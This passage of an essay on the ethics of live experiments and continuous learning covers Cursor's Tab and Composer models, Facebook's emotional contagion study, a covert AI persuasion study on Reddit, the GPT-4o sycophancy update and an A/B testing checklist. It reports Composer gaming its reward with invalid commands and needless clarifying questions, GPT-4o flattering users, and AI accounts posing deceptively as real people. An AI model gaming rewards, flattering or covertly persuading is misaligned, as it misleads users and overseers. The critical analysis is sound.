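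The aim was to show fewer unwanted suggestions, because they distract people. A company could train a second model to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion, and hide the ones with poor chances. Cursor instead changed the Tab model itself through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for actions that turn out well. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected score of a suggestion is

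$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Tab then learns by a policy gradient method. The model chooses partly at random, and training makes the choices that scored well more likely and the others less likely. In symbols, if $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $x$ for the state of the code, $a$ for the action and $R$ for its reward, the direction of improvement is

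$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big].$$

The average on the right is over actions chosen by the current model. After each update, the old data come from the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new one to users and collect fresh reactions, which took one and a half to two hours. Reweighting the old records, as the job-training agency does, would work badly here because there are so many ways to continue a piece of code that the two models' suggestions rarely overlap.

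The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28% higher, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. For example, if the old accept rate was 30%, the old model would have had 30 acceptances and 70 rejections per 100 suggestions. The new model would make 79 suggestions instead, with 30 acceptances and 49 rejections.

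Tab passes all five tests. A programmer can see a bad suggestion at a glance and dismiss it by typing, and an improved model reaches the same people within hours. The measure is also fairly accurate, since programmers usually know what they were about to write. However, they sometimes accept code with a mistake in it, and the reward counts that as a success.

### Retraining an agent every few hours

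Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a harder case because it edits files and runs commands instead of proposing the next few words. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains why the company began training it on live use. Developers normally train such agents in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate.

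Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests the new version for any serious decline. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions, the training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the programmer's code. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. These gains are modest for one test, but a company that repeats the cycle several times a day may accumulate many of them.

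Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative score. Cursor then began counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction, but staff noticed the trend and changed the reward.

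Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because a simulation only records a higher score, while real users have work to finish and complain when they can't. The argument has some merit, and the users in these two cases probably lost only a little time. But it holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both cases it didn't. The needless questions stopped because somebody was watching a separate figure, the rate of editing, not because dissatisfied users responded. A company that learns live needs several such figures that play no part in the reward.

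Composer passes the tests by a smaller margin than Tab. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their files, but they can't take back a password the agent has exposed. A faulty edit may also harm people outside the experiment if it ends up in software they use. It can stay in the code for months because nobody has found the flaw.

The case for learning live may get weaker as agents improve. At present, Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user would judge finished work. That may be better for training, but each mistake would waste more of the user's time and be harder to trace.

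### Facebook's test of emotions

Facebook's best-known experiment looked harmless when judged by its average effect. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between friends through the News Feed, the stream of posts users see first. The experiment covered 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time a person loaded the feed, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For the control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random.

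People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. Participants who posted anything that week wrote about 200 words each, so the difference was about one positive word for every five people. Showing people fewer negative posts had the opposite effect, which was about as small.

But word counts are a poor measure of harm. Seeing fewer positive posts also made people write about 3% less, and the analysis covered only people who posted at least once, so it would have missed anyone who felt too low to post. Roughly 340,000 people had emotional posts held back. If that had seriously hurt one in 100,000 of them, it would have hurt three or four people, too few to visibly change the averages. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the experiment could not have detected it.

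The researchers themselves argued that small effects matter on a network of this size. They estimated that even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013, and they suggested that the findings were important for public health. If so, it is hard to call the experiment trivial for the people in it.

The paper treated users' agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics rules didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that a private company was not obliged to follow the federal rules on research. He was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with getting informed consent and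 letting people opt out.

In the company's response, *Research at Facebook*, chief technology officer Schroepfer (2014) explained that Facebook had wanted to check earlier claims that friends' happy posts made people feel bad. He conceded that it should have considered non-experimental methods and sought review from a wider and more senior group. The company introduced a stricter internal review for research on particular groups or on deeply personal matters such as emotions.

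Researchers could study emotional contagion without manipulating anyone's feed. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), including Kramer, used the weather in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, published three months before the paper on the experiment. Rain changes the emotional tone of what people post, and the researchers found that it also changes what their friends post in cities where it isn't raining. Like the caseworkers' rota, rain varies for reasons unrelated to people's characters. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) later studied the question on Twitter by observation alone, citing the ethical concerns about Facebook's method. They compared what users had seen with a statistical model of what they would have seen without contagion, which leaves more room for confounders than using rain does.

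Records could show whether emotions spread online, but they gave less direct evidence of what happens when a company hides a certain kind of post, because no company in the records had done that. If Facebook had been planning to filter emotional posts, it would have had a better reason to experiment and a stronger duty to ask people first.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds outside a laboratory. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes how they posted AI-written arguments from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling anyone.

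The software assigned each post at random to one of three methods. The first wrote a generic reply using only the post. The second personalised the reply using the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another language model had guessed from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, chose one through a knockout tournament judged by a language model, and waited about 15 minutes before posting it. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

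| Method | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Trained on successful replies | 9% |
| Human comments | 3% |

The profiling thus added almost nothing measurable, although it was the most intrusive part of the study. The gap between AI and human comments is large, but the researchers replied to 1,061 posts and analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that users later deleted. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the figures for AI are too high.

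The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The accounts posted 1,783 AI comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

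The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the question was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They had a point about the evidence, since most earlier studies used paid participants who knew they were being watched. During the four months, nobody on the forum said they suspected that AI had written the comments, which is useful to know if propagandists might do the same.

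The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It declined to push for suppressing the findings because it considered the insights important and the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not low-risk. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in research are providing a service, so researchers have to tell them about even low risks.

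Reddit then threatened legal action, and the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. 404 Media also reports that an ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and advised changes, but its advice wasn't binding. A spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to consult online communities before experiments begin.

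The university's judgement is understandable if each comment is considered alone, because someone who asked for counterarguments got one. But the contact seemed natural only because the software was pretending to be a person, and nobody could undo or object to something they didn't know about. An invented story of rape may also affect a real survivor quite differently from other readers. The forum's members gained nothing they had asked for, and all of them now have reason to wonder whether they are arguing with people. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether the forum can serve its purpose if members can't trust that they are.

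Researchers could have studied part of the question less intrusively. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, and the moderators had no objection to researchers who observe data or ask for help in advance. Old discussions don't show whether participants would have changed their minds after reading a new reply. Volunteers who knew that some of the replies came from AI, but not which ones, could have helped answer that.

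### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. By the company's own account, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in early May that it had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions, which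 it later called the wrong decision.

More users or a longer trial would not necessarily have helped, because the trial measured users' approval rather than the quality of the advice. A programmer who sees a bad suggestion rejects it, but someone who gets flattering advice may well give it a thumbs-up, so training on such ratings can make the advice worse while the score improves. Testers who had been asked to look for flaws were a better guide to quality than users' approval.

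OpenAI could restore the old model within days, but it couldn't take back what the new one had already told people. This matters far more when someone has quit a job or stopped taking a medicine because of a conversation than when they have followed a recipe. OpenAI said it had learned how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so the product had become less suitable for live learning as its use changed.

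The trial reached few people, and most people were exposed when OpenAI released the update to everyone. This supports Meyer's view that a release can be a larger experiment than the trial before it. A small trial that properly measured sycophancy would have protected far more people than it put at risk.

### A checklist for A/B tests

*The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for companies that want to do more than obey the law. Its four principles, borrowed from medical ethics, are to respect people's choices, treat them fairly, avoid harming them, and do them some good. Companies would apply the principles by filling in an "A/B Test Card" of 15 questions, ranging from the reason for a test to the publication of its results.

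One of the card's first questions is whether an experiment is the only way to find the answer. If a test would expose people to unnecessary harm, the company should use existing data instead, as scientists did to establish that smoking causes cancer. Polonioli and colleagues also advise a trial run on past records before any live test, so that companies experiment only when they are really uncertain.

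They generally prefer that companies ask explicitly for consent. When that is impracticable and the risk is minimal, a company may instead tell people afterwards, or rely on its terms of service if users can opt out at any time. Riskier tests should go to a review board that includes both employees and outsiders, and the company should compensate participants in some way. The board may be less independent than it sounds, because the employees on it could approve a test without the outsiders if the employees all agreed and the review had taken too long.

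Under their version of equipoise, a test becomes unfair when clear evidence favours one version "and most users would be indifferent" about which they get. Taken literally, this would let a company knowingly give people the worse version as long as they cared about the difference. A better rule would forbid a test when clear evidence shows that one version is worse for users in a way that matters to them.

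The card would probably have stopped or at least changed Facebook's experiment. The question about other methods could have led the company to something like the rain study. Polonioli and colleagues cite Facebook's experiment as an example of one that needs informed consent and compensation.

We can be less sure that the card would have stopped the Zurich study. The researchers had ethics approval, had registered their plan, had someone check each comment and intended to tell the forum afterwards, so they could have given good answers to several questions. The study fails badly on deception and on vulnerable users, but a company that adds up its answers might let the good ones outweigh the bad. Polonioli and colleagues say that questions about autonomy and harm count for more than one about registration, but it would be safer to treat a serious failure on either autonomy or harm as decisive.

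The card's item on stopping a test is the most useful one for GPT-4o. It recommends "ethics-based guardrail metrics", measures of harm that a company watches alongside its commercial results. The card could only have prompted OpenAI to ask which harms to measure, and OpenAI would still have had to think of sycophancy as one of them.

Excluding vulnerable people, as the framework recommends, is also hard for a company that doesn't know who they are. Finding out may require the sort of profiling that made the Zurich study objectionable. And if the company then releases the new version to everyone, the excluded people get something nobody has tested on people like them. For a product that many vulnerable people use, it is better to limit what the experiment may change.

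Continuous learning doesn't fit a form designed for single tests. A company that retrains a model every five hours would need about 1,750 cards a year. Polonioli and colleagues distinguish tests that adjust a system while it pursues the same goal from tests that change the goal. Based on this distinction, Cursor could have its reward, monitoring and limits on Composer's actions reviewed once, and again whenever it changes any of them. The versions in between would need only automatic checks.

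### Sorting products by the tests

The table applies the tests to five kinds of product. Taking part requires almost no effort in any of them, and people use all of them often except credit offers. What the company changes matters as much as the product. A lender can test button colours in its app, and a companion chatbot can learn to reply faster, without affecting anyone's debts or attachments. But a button layout is harmful if it hides the way to cancel a subscription.

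| What the company varies | One mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Do the same users gain soon? | Vulnerable users and build-up | Live learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button layout | A moment's confusion | Yes, at once | Yes | Little risk | Acceptable |
| Code completion | A brief distraction | Yes, by typing on | Yes | Accepted errors can spread to other software | Acceptable, with checks on the accepted code |
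| News ranking | A dull or upsetting story | Only partly | Only if clicks reflect what readers value | Effects on mood and opinion may build up over months | Small adjustments only; review any change of goal |
| A companion chatbot's personality | Usually slight, occasionally grave | The model, but not advice already taken | Doubtful if the measure is approval or time spent | Lonely or young users may become dependent | Not acceptable without consent and outside review |
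| Credit offers | Possibly years of debt | Rarely | No, since most people seldom borrow | Falls hardest on people short of money | Not acceptable; use records or a small, limited trial |
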